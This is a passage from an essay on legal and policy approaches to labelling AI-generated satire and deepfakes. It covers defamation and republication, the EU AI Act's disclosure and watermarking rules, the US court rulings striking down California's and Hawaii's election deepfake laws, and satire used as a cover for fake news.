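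The closest ruling is an Australian one, *Samsun Pty Ltd and Others v Andrew Wily and Another* (2000). The defendants said that their press release defamed nobody. Justice Kirby, of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, reasoned that if they were right, they were not responsible for other people republishing it in a different form that was defamatory. English decisions are similar. *Dar Al Arkan Real Estate Development Com v Al Refai and Others* (2013) allows a claim where the repeater changes the wording, but only if the original words were defamatory and the repeat conveys the same message. Simkins' *Reputation Update* describes how Anna Turley, a former Labour MP, sued the trade union Unite over a statement it had supplied to a website. Unite was liable because the statement was itself seriously defamatory.

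The Defamation Act 2013 requires claimants in England to prove serious harm, and some point to the wide readership of later reports as evidence. The footballer Mamadou Sakho did this when he sued the World Anti-Doping Agency over emails to four journalists. According to the law firm Wiggin, Mrs Justice Steyn found no precedent for deciding what a republication means when the claimant has not sued over it separately. A claimant could therefore argue that the court should consider how viewers understood copies reposted without the label. I would not expect this to succeed against a properly labelled parody, because the Act kept the old requirement of a defamatory meaning and added serious harm to it.

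A creator whose label was poor faces more legal risk. If ordinary viewers of the first post would have missed the notice, which is the risk Lord Nicholls described, the original was defamatory, and the creator may also have to pay for the damage done by foreseeable copies. A creator who gives a friend an unlabelled file and asks him to post it as real also risks liability, because the creator is taking part in publishing the copy. Defamation law therefore gives creators a reason to label the first post clearly, but almost no reason to choose a label that stays on copies.

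### What the EU counts as a deep fake

Legislators can impose the labelling duty that defamation law lacks. The European Union did so in its AI Act. Article 50(4), which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires deployers who use AI to make or alter a deep fake to disclose that the content is artificial. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a purely personal, non-professional activity.

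The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on July 20, 2026, explain how the Commission reads the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. National authorities will probably follow them until the Court rules.

The Commission divides the definition of a deep fake into four parts:

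- The content must closely resemble its subject, though it need not be identical.
- The subject must be "existing", which for the Commission includes anything that plausibly could exist or could have existed.
- The subject must be a person, an object, a place, an entity such as an animal, or an event.
- The content must falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

The second part extends the law well beyond defamation. A realistic film of a flood that never happened can be a deep fake even though it harms nobody's reputation. A film of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is too unrealistic to count. In the fourth part, "authentic" refers to where the content came from, and "truthful" refers to whether what it shows is correct.

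Whether content is a deep fake depends on how it would appear to the people likely to see it, so a creator who never meant to fool anybody can still have made one. The European Commission says creators must consider children, elderly people and others who know less about AI, if such people are foreseeably in the audience, rather than an average viewer. Content that would falsely appear authentic to that group alone may be a deep fake. In English libel law, the test is only how the ordinary reader would understand the content, so a parody could easily be harmless in a libel case and still be a deep fake under the Commission's approach.

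The setting can also keep a realistic film outside the definition, because content might not falsely appear authentic if its foreseeable audience does not expect it to be real. A cloned voice on a podcast that listeners know for its AI impressions might need no label. A new film like the Harris video would almost certainly need one, since one of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is an AI-made video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech.

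The duty to label reaches some creators outside Europe. The Commission includes deployers in other countries who foresee that people in the EU will see the result, and gives posting deep fakes on the open internet as an example. A satirist in California who posts on YouTube for a living could be covered, though a fine might be hard to enforce there.

### The lighter rule for satire

Article 50(4) sets a milder disclosure rule for deep fakes in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". Creators must still disclose that the work contains AI-made or altered content, but in a way that does not hamper its display or enjoyment. The European Commission defines satirical works as those intended to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour, including irony and mockery. Its example is an altered image of a politician in a scene clearly meant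 to make fun of his policies.

The word "evidently" is the main limit on this category. The satire must be evident to the people who see it, and the Commission wants authorities to read the category strictly, leaving out anything ambiguous. The factors it lists are whether the style is typical of satire, whether people associate the platform or place with satire, and what the audience expects. If a work is partly satirical and partly informative, the ordinary rule applies.

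Satire that closely imitates its target is therefore the most likely to fall outside the lighter rule. The script of the Harris video was full of exaggeration, but Farid and Weissman still disagreed about whether most people would believe it. An authority that interpreted the category strictly could decide that the video was not evidently satirical, even on Kohls's own page.

The choice of rule decides where the label goes. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a set of voluntary commitments published on June 10. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and companies that don't sign may face closer scrutiny.

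For an ordinary deep fake, signatories promise to embed an icon or label containing the letters "AI" in the content, or to use an equivalent such as an overlay that appears to be on it. In a video, the label must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. The drafters say the repeats are for people who join late and for screenshots and clips, and they encourage signatories to keep the label on screen throughout. Audio must begin with a short spoken disclaimer.

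The European Commission's code lets creators of satire put the label outside the frame, next to the video or in the accompanying description, provided that viewers can notice it without clicking anything when they first see the work. But a label outside the frame does not carry over when someone uploads the video again, as happened to Kohls's title. The drafters planned for clips and screenshots in the ordinary rule, but exempted parodies from it, even though people often clip and screenshot them. They do encourage signatories to work with platforms and publishers to keep labels attached during distribution, including labels on satire, but this is voluntary.

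Viewers also learn less from the EU label than from a parody label. The EU icons read "AI generated" or "AI modified", and the drafters state that disclosure isn't meant to indicate whether content is trustworthy. A real campaign advertisement with an AI-made shot of a crowd could carry the same icon as a film that shows a candidate saying invented lines. Viewers who saw the icon on the Harris video would have learned that AI had altered something, but not that Harris had never spoken the lines. Kohls's "PARODY" label was more useful to them, but it would not have met Article 50(4) on its own because it did not disclose the use of AI. A creator who wants to comply with the law and keep viewers from mistaking fiction for fact needs both labels.

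### When a copy turns up somewhere else

Two of the Commission's three signs of satire, where a work appears and what its audience expects, depend on the setting. When someone reposts a film from a comedy channel on an account that looks like a news service, only the third sign, its style, remains. An identical copy may therefore not be evidently satirical even if the original was.

Under the timing rule, people must receive the disclosure by the time of their first exposure. The European Commission explains that this means the first exposure of each new viewer, not just of the first person to see the content. Taken alone, the rule could make a creator responsible for informing everyone who ever sees a copy.

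Point 115 of the guidelines limits this. When deciding whether a work falsely appears authentic, creators need not consider third parties spreading it beyond the audience they could reasonably foresee from the channels they meant to use. The Commission gives the examples of a deep fake on the subscriber-only part of a website and one in a corporate newsletter. If a subscriber leaks the deep fake, the company need not have considered everyone who might then see it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which went out for consultation in May, set no such limit and told creators to consider the people who might "at some point" see the content.

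Both examples concern closed channels, but most satire is public. A creator who posts a political film on X can foresee that strangers will see it and, in a general way, that some will see it without its caption. Those who see it without the caption could be counted as third parties' viewers, for whom the creator is not responsible, or as part of the creator's foreseeable audience, because popular clips are normally copied. The Commission's wording doesn't settle which reading is right, but Waller's "significant risk" test would favour the second for someone with 360,000 subscribers.

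Point 115 also concerns only whether something is a deep fake. The passage on satire has no matching sentence, and there the Commission asks whether the satire is evident to "the natural persons exposed to it", which includes anyone who sees an unlabelled copy. I think the limit in point 115 probably applies to satire too, since it would be odd to ignore a leak when deciding whether a film is a deep fake but count it when deciding whether the film is satire. But a creator can't be sure until an authority or a court says so.

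The Commission accepts that a creator can comply by using a very large platform's labelling tool, if the resulting label is clear, but only "within the context of" that platform. Using YouTube's tool therefore covers only viewers on YouTube. If someone downloads the film and posts it on Telegram, the label probably won't carry over, and the creator has to rely on the argument about foreseeable audiences.

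A cautious creator can avoid the uncertainty about copies by following the ordinary rule and embedding an on-screen label, which takes a few minutes. The uncertainty matters much more to creators who think such a label would ruin the film.

### Amateurs, reposters and platforms

The duty applies to people and companies that use AI professionally. According to the European Commission, that includes anyone who regularly benefits economically from the activity, or who acts as part of a business, trade or freelance job. Avital and Vromen's production company would probably qualify, as would Kohls if his channel regularly earns him money. Employees do not count separately from their employer. A company that commissions an advertisement does not count either if it leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI.

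Amateurs are exempt from the labelling duty, and the European Commission widened that exemption after its May draft. In the draft, the Commission reasoned that an activity had to be both personal and non-professional to be exempt, and that a public deep fake that might affect debate on a matter of public interest was not personal. In its example, someone who made a deep fake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and shared it on social media would have had to label it. The final version drops that example, and its list of exempt uses includes individuals who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media.

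The final text protects ordinary people from a regulator's attention when they mock a politician, and it gives them a simple rule. However, two people could post the same film on the same day and only one would have to label it. The argument that creators can foresee misuse and label their work with little effort applies to amateurs too. Adding a notice takes them the same few minutes, and a stranger who sees the mayor's invented confession will not know whether its maker earns money from videos.

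A court might prefer the draft's reading. EU data protection law has a similar exemption for "purely personal or household" activity. *Lindqvist* (2003) concerned a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a home page. The Court of Justice held that an earlier version of the exemption did not cover publishing information on the internet to an indefinite number of people. The AI Act serves a different purpose, and the court could decide that the same words mean something different there. Still, the guidelines do not bind the court, so they may not protect amateurs who rely on them.

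Article 50(4) of the AI Act does not cover reposters and platforms because they did not decide how the AI system was used. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms and others who merely distribute AI-made content to preserve its labels, and encourages professionals who pass it on to inform their viewers. The Act requires neither, although other laws may apply. A broadcaster that shows an amateur's deep fake, for example, may have to label it under media rules. Very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries.

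Cropping the AI icon out of a satirical film and posting the rest as news does not break Article 50(4). A professional who used an AI tool to erase the icon might become a deployer by doing so, but ordinary cropping needs no AI. The cropped copy no longer looks like satire, yet perhaps nobody owes its viewers a label, since the creator complied when publishing and the reposter has no duty to add one.

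### Complaints and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce creators' duty to label. The Commission's AI Office handles only the few cases where one company supplies both the AI model and the system built on it, and uses that system to make the deep fake. The authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. A politician shown in a copy without the label could therefore ask an authority to look into the creator without having to prove damage to her reputation.

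The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure applies, so a two-person studio with a turnover of €200,000 could pay at most €6,000. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was and whether it was negligent or intentional, which should help a satirist who thought the joke was obvious.

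The European Commission exempts deep fakes made before August 2, 2026 from labelling, so the Harris and Gaza films would need no label even if the law had applied to their makers. The Commission encourages anyone who still distributes older, unlabelled deep fakes to add a label, but does not expect them to search their archives.

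## The case that satirists owe no label

Satirists say that a label can ruin the joke, whereas the argument for labelling assumes that it only takes the creator a few minutes. They argue that satire works by being believable for a moment, and that a notice in the picture spoils that moment. They also argue that people who have told their own audience the truth should not bear the consequences when somebody else hides it.

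### Telling a joke with a straight face

The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, argued that satirists owe no label in a brief to the US Supreme Court in October 2022. The brief supported Anthony Novak, who in 2016 made a Facebook page imitating that of the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post advertised a police job and strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. Novak took the page down after about twelve hours, but officers searched his home and he spent four days in jail. A jury later acquitted him of disrupting police work. He sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in *Novak v. City of Parma*.

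The Onion's lawyers wrote, "Parody functions by tricking people into thinking that it is real." They argued that readers accept the imitation because its form is familiar, until they reach a detail too absurd to be true. Catching the mistake shows readers how much they trusted the form, and a warning at the top would prevent that. The lawyers complained that the appeals court seemed to protect parodists only if they "pop the balloon in advance".

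The Onion's lawyers admitted that some readers never catch the mistake. Iran's Fars news agency once repeated an Onion story that rural white Americans preferred Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, to Barack Obama. But they argued that courts should ask how a reasonable reader would understand a parody, and that a reasonable reader needs no disclaimer. The European Commission comes close to the opposite standard when it tells creators to consider children and people who know little about AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear Novak's case in February 2023, so it has never ruled on The Onion's argument.

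The Babylon Bee, the satirical site whose Twitter story Donald Trump once retweeted, has made the same case about AI. Its lawyers say that satire gets its power from "proximity to the original", a phrase a judge repeats in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). They treat being mistaken for news as a sign of quality. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), they note that Snopes consulted 15 sources about the headline "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg". Snopes first found that the story had no basis in fact and only later classed it as satire.

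The lawyers also point out that Newsom wanted Kohls's video banned even though its title called it a parody. They want other users to correct misleading posts, and defamation and privacy law to deal with people who do real damage. Their clients include Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who enjoys Kohls's work. She wanted to repost the Harris video but held back because of AB 2655, the companion law on platforms. Rickert knew the video was a joke and did not want to fool anyone.

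### What *Hustler v. Falwell* protects

American satirists rely most on a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*. *Hustler* had published a parody of a Campari advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a prominent preacher, described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reader could reasonably have taken the page as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that public figures cannot win damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact and they can prove the same fault that a defamation claim requires.

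The justices wrote that American political debate "would have been considerably poorer" without satirical cartoons. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) quotes that passage and applies it to AI images of politicians.

However, *Hustler* had labelled its parody. Small print at the foot of the page read "ad parody – not to be taken seriously", and the contents page listed the item as fiction. The notice did not spare Falwell any distress or make the page less savage. The decision therefore strongly protects parody that readers recognise, which helps a creator like Kohls if someone else removes his label. It gives weaker support to the claim that a notice ruins satire, and the justices had no reason to consider whether a state could require one.

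### *Kohls v. Bonta*

AB 2839 brought that question before Judge John Mendez in California. The law covered digitally made or altered recordings that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person. One part dealt with recordings that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not, if this was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Other parts dealt with election officials, ballots and voting machines. Parody was exempt if it carried a notice saying it had been "manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say that lawmakers replaced an outright exemption for satire with this requirement.

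Recipients of an unlabelled work could ask a court to stop its distribution and award damages and legal fees, even against someone who "republishes" it. This liability covered the reposters many people blame most for stripping context, but it also covered fans like Rickert.

In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free speech law. A state that regulates speech by its content must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. AB 2839 applied only to certain topics, treated broadcasters more leniently than satirists, and favoured one viewpoint, since a fake that made a candidate look better was legal.

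California replied that the law resembled the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez disagreed because those rules generally require actual harm, while AB 2839 required only that harm be likely. The state also could not rely on falsity alone, because in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court had protected a man who lied about winning the Medal of Honor.

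Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that political deepfakes threaten them, but he ruled against California because it had not met its burden of proving that other methods would fail. He thought the state could rely on existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. It could also pass a narrower law, for example one against false statements about when and where to vote, or one that let only the candidates who were harmed sue. He also favoured fact-checking and public education, and cited evidence from the satirists' expert that X's community notes and its chatbot, Grok, already correct falsehoods on a large scale.

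The Harris video does not fit that part of the ruling well. Musk's post spread widely without a community note, and Grok later misidentified the photographs of troops in Los Angeles. Existing legal claims may not help viewers either, since Harris would have had to sue over a parody that Kohls had labelled. But Mendez did not have to find that his alternatives worked well, because California bore the burden of proof and he thought it had turned to censorship before trying them.

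He considered the notice separately. California compared it to the disclosures that campaign donors must make, which courts judge less strictly. Mendez held that forcing artists to add words to their own work is different, and that even a factual notice fails if it is too burdensome. In many videos, letters of the required size would have filled the screen. He wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke."

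That sentence became the best-known part of the decision, but Mendez cited no evidence about how labels affect jokes, and the required size of the lettering gave him a stronger argument. California offered to drop the size rule, but he refused to save the exemption that way because the remaining rule would have required notices on satire but not on humourless fakes meant to deceive. So the ruling leaves some doubt about whether a law requiring a small notice on every realistic fake of a candidate would be constitutional. Such a law would still face strict scrutiny, and California would need much better evidence than it offered here.

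Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague, because the same fake might hurt a candidate with some voters and help the candidate with others. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, she took no position. His order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement. Other satirists would have to rely on his reasoning if the state pursued them.

### *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*

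Hawaii's Act 191 went further in some respects. From February of each election year until the general election, it was a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, but an offender who intended to cause violence faced a felony charge. The people depicted could sue for damages, as could groups representing voters likely to be deceived.

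The Act had no exemption for satire. A speaker could avoid liability only with a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any other text in it. Anyone who had edited existing material also had to cite the originals. The state's lawyer conceded that the Act covered a private message seen by only one person, because "distribute" meant conveying information by any means.

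The Babylon Bee sued over Hawaii's election deepfake law with Dawn O'Brien, a state resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. She wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one reading "Satire and parody require labels". She said she would stay silent rather than add a disclaimer or risk prosecution. Bloomberg Law's *Satirical Babylon Bee Sues Over Hawaii Election Deepfake Law* (2025) quotes the plaintiffs as saying the law "chills and restrains satirists".

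Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for them on January 30, 2026, three days before the Act's restrictions were due to resume. She also applied strict scrutiny and accepted that the state had a compelling interest. Unlike Mendez, she did not think the law favoured a viewpoint on its face, since it covered flattering fakes too, but she expected it to favour one in practice because no candidate would sue over a fake that won them votes.

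Hawaii's expert said that corrections come too late because deepfakes are realistic, spread fast and stay in the memory. The satirists' expert, Christopher Lucas, said the same is true of written falsehoods, and cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced their spread. Park called corrections a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence". The experts agreed that teaching people to assess media helps them spot fakes. Hawaii's objection that teaching costs more than a ban failed because, under Supreme Court precedent, a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

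Park also noted that Hawaii already punishes knowingly false information about the time or place of voting, and that the state had not shown why its existing laws were inadequate. She found the Act vague because speakers had to guess how much risk was too much, and officials could decide using their own political judgements.

In both cases, each side had to argue against its usual position. The states said the laws did not threaten satire, because reasonable people do not mistake satire for fact. The satirists answered that people often do. Park listed the fact-checks of The Babylon Bee's stories as evidence that the Act could apply to them, and Mendez relied on California's earlier statement that a voter might have believed the Harris video. The satirists won freedom from labels partly by showing that viewers mistake their work for fact, which is the main reason other people want the labels.

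### Where the cases stand

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025, but the issues on appeal concern AB 2655. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the court in January 2026 to reinstate that law. The satirists answered in March, and the appeal still appears to be pending as of December. They cite Mendez's ruling on AB 2839 as precedent, and that ruling still seems to stand. Their position could weaken, though, because California's promise not to enforce AB 2655 against online services ends if the Ninth Circuit sets aside the judgment.

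Hawaii normally had thirty days to appeal. On March 18, after that period had passed, Calvert wrote that O'Brien was free to post her images, and he mentioned no appeal.

In September 2026, Montana became the third state to lose, when Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the state's election deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (Charles, 2026) describes the law as a ban on undisclosed AI in political advertisements, so the constitutional objection now applies to more than comedians.

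A Minnesota case treated the label differently. Kohls also challenged that state's deepfake law, and in January 2025 a federal judge held that he lacked standing because a video labelled as parody was not the kind of realistic deception the law banned. The creator chose to add the label, and it kept him outside the law regardless of its size.

These cases concern what an American state may force people to do. They do not settle whether a satirist should add a notice anyway. They also do not bind the EU, which requires disclosure even from satirists but lets them place it where it does not spoil the work.

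### What a small notice costs

California's evidence for requiring labels included calls to New Hampshire voters before the January 2024 primary, in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The state's expert said that deepfakes can confuse people and lead some to stay home on election day. Lucas replied that studies comparing deepfakes with false text find small or statistically insignificant effects on beliefs and political attitudes, and the state's expert conceded that research on viewers is limited. The calls are also poor evidence against satire, because they contained an instruction about voting and no joke. A law against lying about elections could cover such calls without restricting Kohls.

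The second part of the reply is that a label can be small. In August 2025, after Mendez had ruled against AB 2655, Newsom's spokeswoman Tara Gallegos defended "commonsense labeling requirements" in a statement that The Washington Stand reported. *Hustler*'s small print supports her, and so do the satirists' own habits. Kohls put "PARODY" in his title and still attracted a huge audience. The Babylon Bee calls itself "the world's best satire site", so its visitors have read a label of sorts. These satirists resist a compulsory notice inside the work.

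Such a notice harms some jokes more than others. The Harris video is funny because of its absurd lines and doesn't need to fool viewers for long, so a word in the corner would have done it little harm. Novak's police advertisement worked only if readers took it for a real one at first, so a label would have ruined it. A notice at the end might suit that kind of joke, much as hidden-camera programmes reveal the trick once it has worked, but viewers who stop early or see a shortened copy would miss it. It also wouldn't have satisfied California or Hawaii, which both required the notice throughout.

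### Satire as an alibi

The strongest objection to exempting satirists from labelling is that anyone can call their work satire. The exemption would also help people who use the word to avoid blame.

Politicians already use the satire defence. In October 2025 Trump posted an AI video of himself dumping brown sludge on protesters, and House Speaker Mike Johnson defended it, saying the president was "using satire to make a point". Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* also describes a Republican advertisement, with a tiny AI watermark in the corner, in which an AI-made Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, speaks words that the real Schumer had said. Few people could have thought the sludge video was real, so calling it satire was a defence against the charge of bad taste. Viewers could easily have mistaken the Schumer footage for a real recording.

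The word does more harm on accounts that publish invented news. Writing for the German broadcaster DW in December 2025, Tereszcuk examined viral posts about three leaders. A TikTok video with over 360,000 views claimed that Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government had fixed the price of petrol at €3 a litre, when it actually cost €1.64. A post on X with over 766,000 views claimed that Britain, under Prime Minister Keir Starmer, had imposed a 10 p.m. curfew and would cut off television and the internet at night. A third video, with 578,000 views, used an imitation of Trump's voice to attack the French and Ukrainian presidents.

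The account behind the Merz video said on its profile that "All videos are satire" and contain no real statements. Tereszcuk reports no such notice for the other two. Some users laughed in the comments on such videos, but many took the claims seriously. The British curfew story also spread from TikTok to Facebook and X, where people couldn't see the original account.

The "Basin Creek retirement village" is a gentler example. In October 2025 a video of elderly people in punning Halloween costumes, such as a "J" walker and a "waist" of time, drew 1.9 million likes on Instagram. PolitiFact found that the people and the village did not exist. The clips came from a TikTok account that described Basin Creek as a "fictional world". The account's creator made them with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the Sora watermark before posting them on TikTok. The account linked to a shop selling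 $29.99 shirts, where a pop-up told customers that their purchases would "help keep Basin Creek running". The shop did not mention that the village was fictional.

### Telling fiction from the alibi

The signals in the work, the account's history, how the account earns money and where the notice appears all help to distinguish a satirist from someone who uses the word as an excuse.

Satire usually contains something that lets an attentive viewer work out that it is invented, such as an exaggeration or a recognisable target. The Merz video had neither. It used real footage in the style of a news bulletin, and its petrol price was alarming but not absurd at a time when Germans were arguing about rising carbon prices. The Basin Creek puns show that the scene is comic, but real people wear funny costumes too. The only clues that these people were invented were mistakes, such as a necklace that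 disappears.

An account's earlier posts may show whether it has a comic voice. The Merz account reused a few templates, with phrases such as "breaking news", and DW's fact-checkers found several others posting similar videos about him. One warned that people who went to work sick would be fined. Basin Creek had a better record, since its creator kept adding to one invented place and used the same name on Sora. Judging by earlier posts is unfair to beginners, though. Novak's page, for example, existed for only half a day.

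Satirists need to earn a living too, so making money doesn't show that an account is deceptive. It is more useful to ask whether the account would still make that money if every viewer knew the truth. The Babylon Bee would, since its readers come for jokes. TikTok pays accounts once they have at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in 30 days, and a false price shock attracts views because people believe it. Eva Maitland of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, thinks the quantity and poor quality of such videos suggest that their makers want income more than influence. Basin Creek probably makes money both from people who buy a shirt because they like the joke and from people who pay to support residents they don't know are fictional.

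A sincere notice appears where viewers could mistake the fiction for fact. The Merz account's notice was on its profile page, which people watching the video in their feeds had no reason to open. Basin Creek's was in the TikTok description but not in the shop, where believing the fiction cost people money. Removing the watermark also counts against the creator, although Sora's mark showed only that AI had made the clips, and some artists would remove it because it spoiled the picture.

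On this evidence, the Merz account was using satire as an excuse. Basin Creek looks like genuine fiction with a misleading shop. Its creator could fix that with a one-sentence disclosure beside the shirts and keep the village and the puns. Consumer protection law already covers deceptive selling, so requiring the disclosure would not take a special law about AI comedy.

Novak's case shows why no single test should be decisive. He deleted comments that told readers his page was fake, and he copied the police's warning about the page onto the page itself. A test based only on how he handled those notices would make him a fraud, but the job advertisement alone makes it plain that he was mocking the police.

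The tests would also make a poor statute. A law protecting "genuine" satire would require officials to judge comedians, and it would invite the same vagueness objection that defeated the California and Hawaii laws. The tests are more useful in court after somebody has suffered a real injury, because judges and juries routinely decide what a defendant knew and intended. There, a disclaimer can count against the person who wrote it. If reasonable viewers took a damaging clip about a public figure as fact, a profile disclaimer that none of its statements are real would help prove that the publisher knew the clip was false.

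## The case for holding AI developers responsible

On the third main view, AI developers should mark every output as AI-made. A court can ask whether a satirist was sincere only if someone finds the satirist, which is often difficult. Developers are easy to find, because fairly few companies make the popular image, video and voice generators. They have offices, lawyers and money, and they compete to make their output realistic. Millions of people may copy a clip, but when a user makes it on a developer's own service, the developer can mark it before anyone crops it or lies about it.

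Jonathan Yunger, whose company makes the tool used to create the "Trump Gaza" film, gave the toolmaker's usual answer that what people do with the results is up to them.

### The tool as a product

A federal appeals court rejected a blunt version of Yunger's answer in *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968). The carmaker argued that it had no duty to design for crashes because crashing is not a car's intended use. The court held that collisions are foreseeable, whoever causes them, and that the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. Under the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998), which many American courts now use, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.

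Applied to synthetic fiction, the argument has four premises:

1. The tool makes pictures or sound that people can mistake for a record of events.
2. Its developer can foresee that users will publish labelled fiction and that others will copy it without the label.
3. A safer design is available, because the tool can put a mark in every output at little cost and without spoiling the work.
4. The mark would prevent a substantial share of the mistakes.

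After the Harris video, no developer could claim it was unforeseeable that a parody would be reposted without its label. Hidden marks also avoid the satirists' complaint that notices kill the joke, since nobody sees or hears them. The main dispute is whether these marks are reliable enough to count as a safer design, and how many viewers they would help.

The argument is a poor basis for claiming damages, because product liability mainly compensates people for injury and damaged property. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers software and will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It allows compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data,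 but not for a ruined reputation or a false belief. Legislators, who can require a safer design before anyone is hurt, have been more receptive to the argument.

### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the Act's word for developers, to mark audio, images, video or text that their systems generate or alter. The mark must be machine-readable, and the output must be detectable as artificial. Under the European Commission's guidelines, software must be able to find and extract the mark without human help. Providers must also give people who may see the content a way to check it, with results that humans can read. National authorities enforce these duties under the EU's system for checking that products comply with the law, so the comparison with product safety has a legal basis.

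The provider's duty to mark AI output does not depend on who uses the tool. In one of the Commission's examples, someone makes a deep fake for a personal Christmas card. The user does not have to label the picture, but the provider must still mark it. A hobbyist's fake confession by the mayor should therefore still carry a hidden mark, even though the hobbyist does not have to label it.

Tools that only do standard editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, are exempt. Imitating a real person's voice or generating realistic video of events that never happened does not count as standard editing.

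The marks and detectors together must meet four requirements:

- *Effective* means that people can use them to tell the system's output from other content.
- *Reliable* means that they identify the output accurately in ordinary conditions, across everything the system makes.
- *Robust* means that they still work after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- *Interoperable* means that detection works across different companies' systems and marking techniques.

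Providers must meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission judges feasibility objectively, so a small company can't use a lack of engineers as an excuse, but no company has to adopt a technique that is still experimental. Cost alone doesn't exempt a company either, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The law firm also warns that robust techniques remain limited. A mark that a skilled attacker can remove may therefore be lawful if nobody knows how to make a better one.

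Disclosure is due by a viewer's first exposure to a clip. For hidden marks, the Commission's guidelines interpret first exposure as the moment when the viewer decides to check the clip and opens the detector. A hidden mark therefore doesn't help someone who sees a copy of a parody, believes it and scrolls on.

### Two marks and three dates

The European Commission's code of practice asks providers who sign it to use two kinds of mark on images, audio and video, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements.

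One is signed metadata, a record attached to the file. The provider's software records that AI made or altered the content, and when, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says the only existing technology that fits the code's description is C2PA, an open standard that technology and media companies developed together. Because the standard is open, any program can read the record. But the record is separate from the content itself, so a screenshot creates a new file without it. The signature would expose a forged record, but it can't show that a record is missing.

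The other is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern of tiny changes in the pixels or sound that a detector looks for statistically. Because the pattern is part of the content, a screen recording can still contain it. However, watermarks usually hold less information than metadata, detectors can make errors, and often only the company that inserted a watermark can detect it. The drafters therefore expect the watermark to identify some copies that have lost their metadata, and the metadata to give a fuller and more certain answer where it remains.

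Signatories must test the combination of marks against recompression, cropping, mirroring, screenshots and even someone filming a screen with a camera. These are the ordinary ways people copy clips. The tests may not show how well marks survive on real platforms, and the code's drafters set no minimum standard for passing. Signatories also promise not to market tools for removing marks, and to forbid users from tampering with the metadata.

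Detection is harder for a viewer who doesn't know which tool made a clip. Kohls never named his software, so someone suspicious of the Harris video would have had to try one company's detector after another. Signatories to the code can solve this in three main ways. They can agree on a standard method for passing queries between detectors, put a public signpost in the content that points to the right detector, or build a shared detector.

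Systems that came onto the market on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply with Article 50(2) from the start. Older systems had until December 2, 2026, so the duty now covers both. The code's signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Nobody has to mark content generated before August 2, 2026.

The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Signing does not protect a company whose marks fail, because authorities can still examine what it does.

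### California's version

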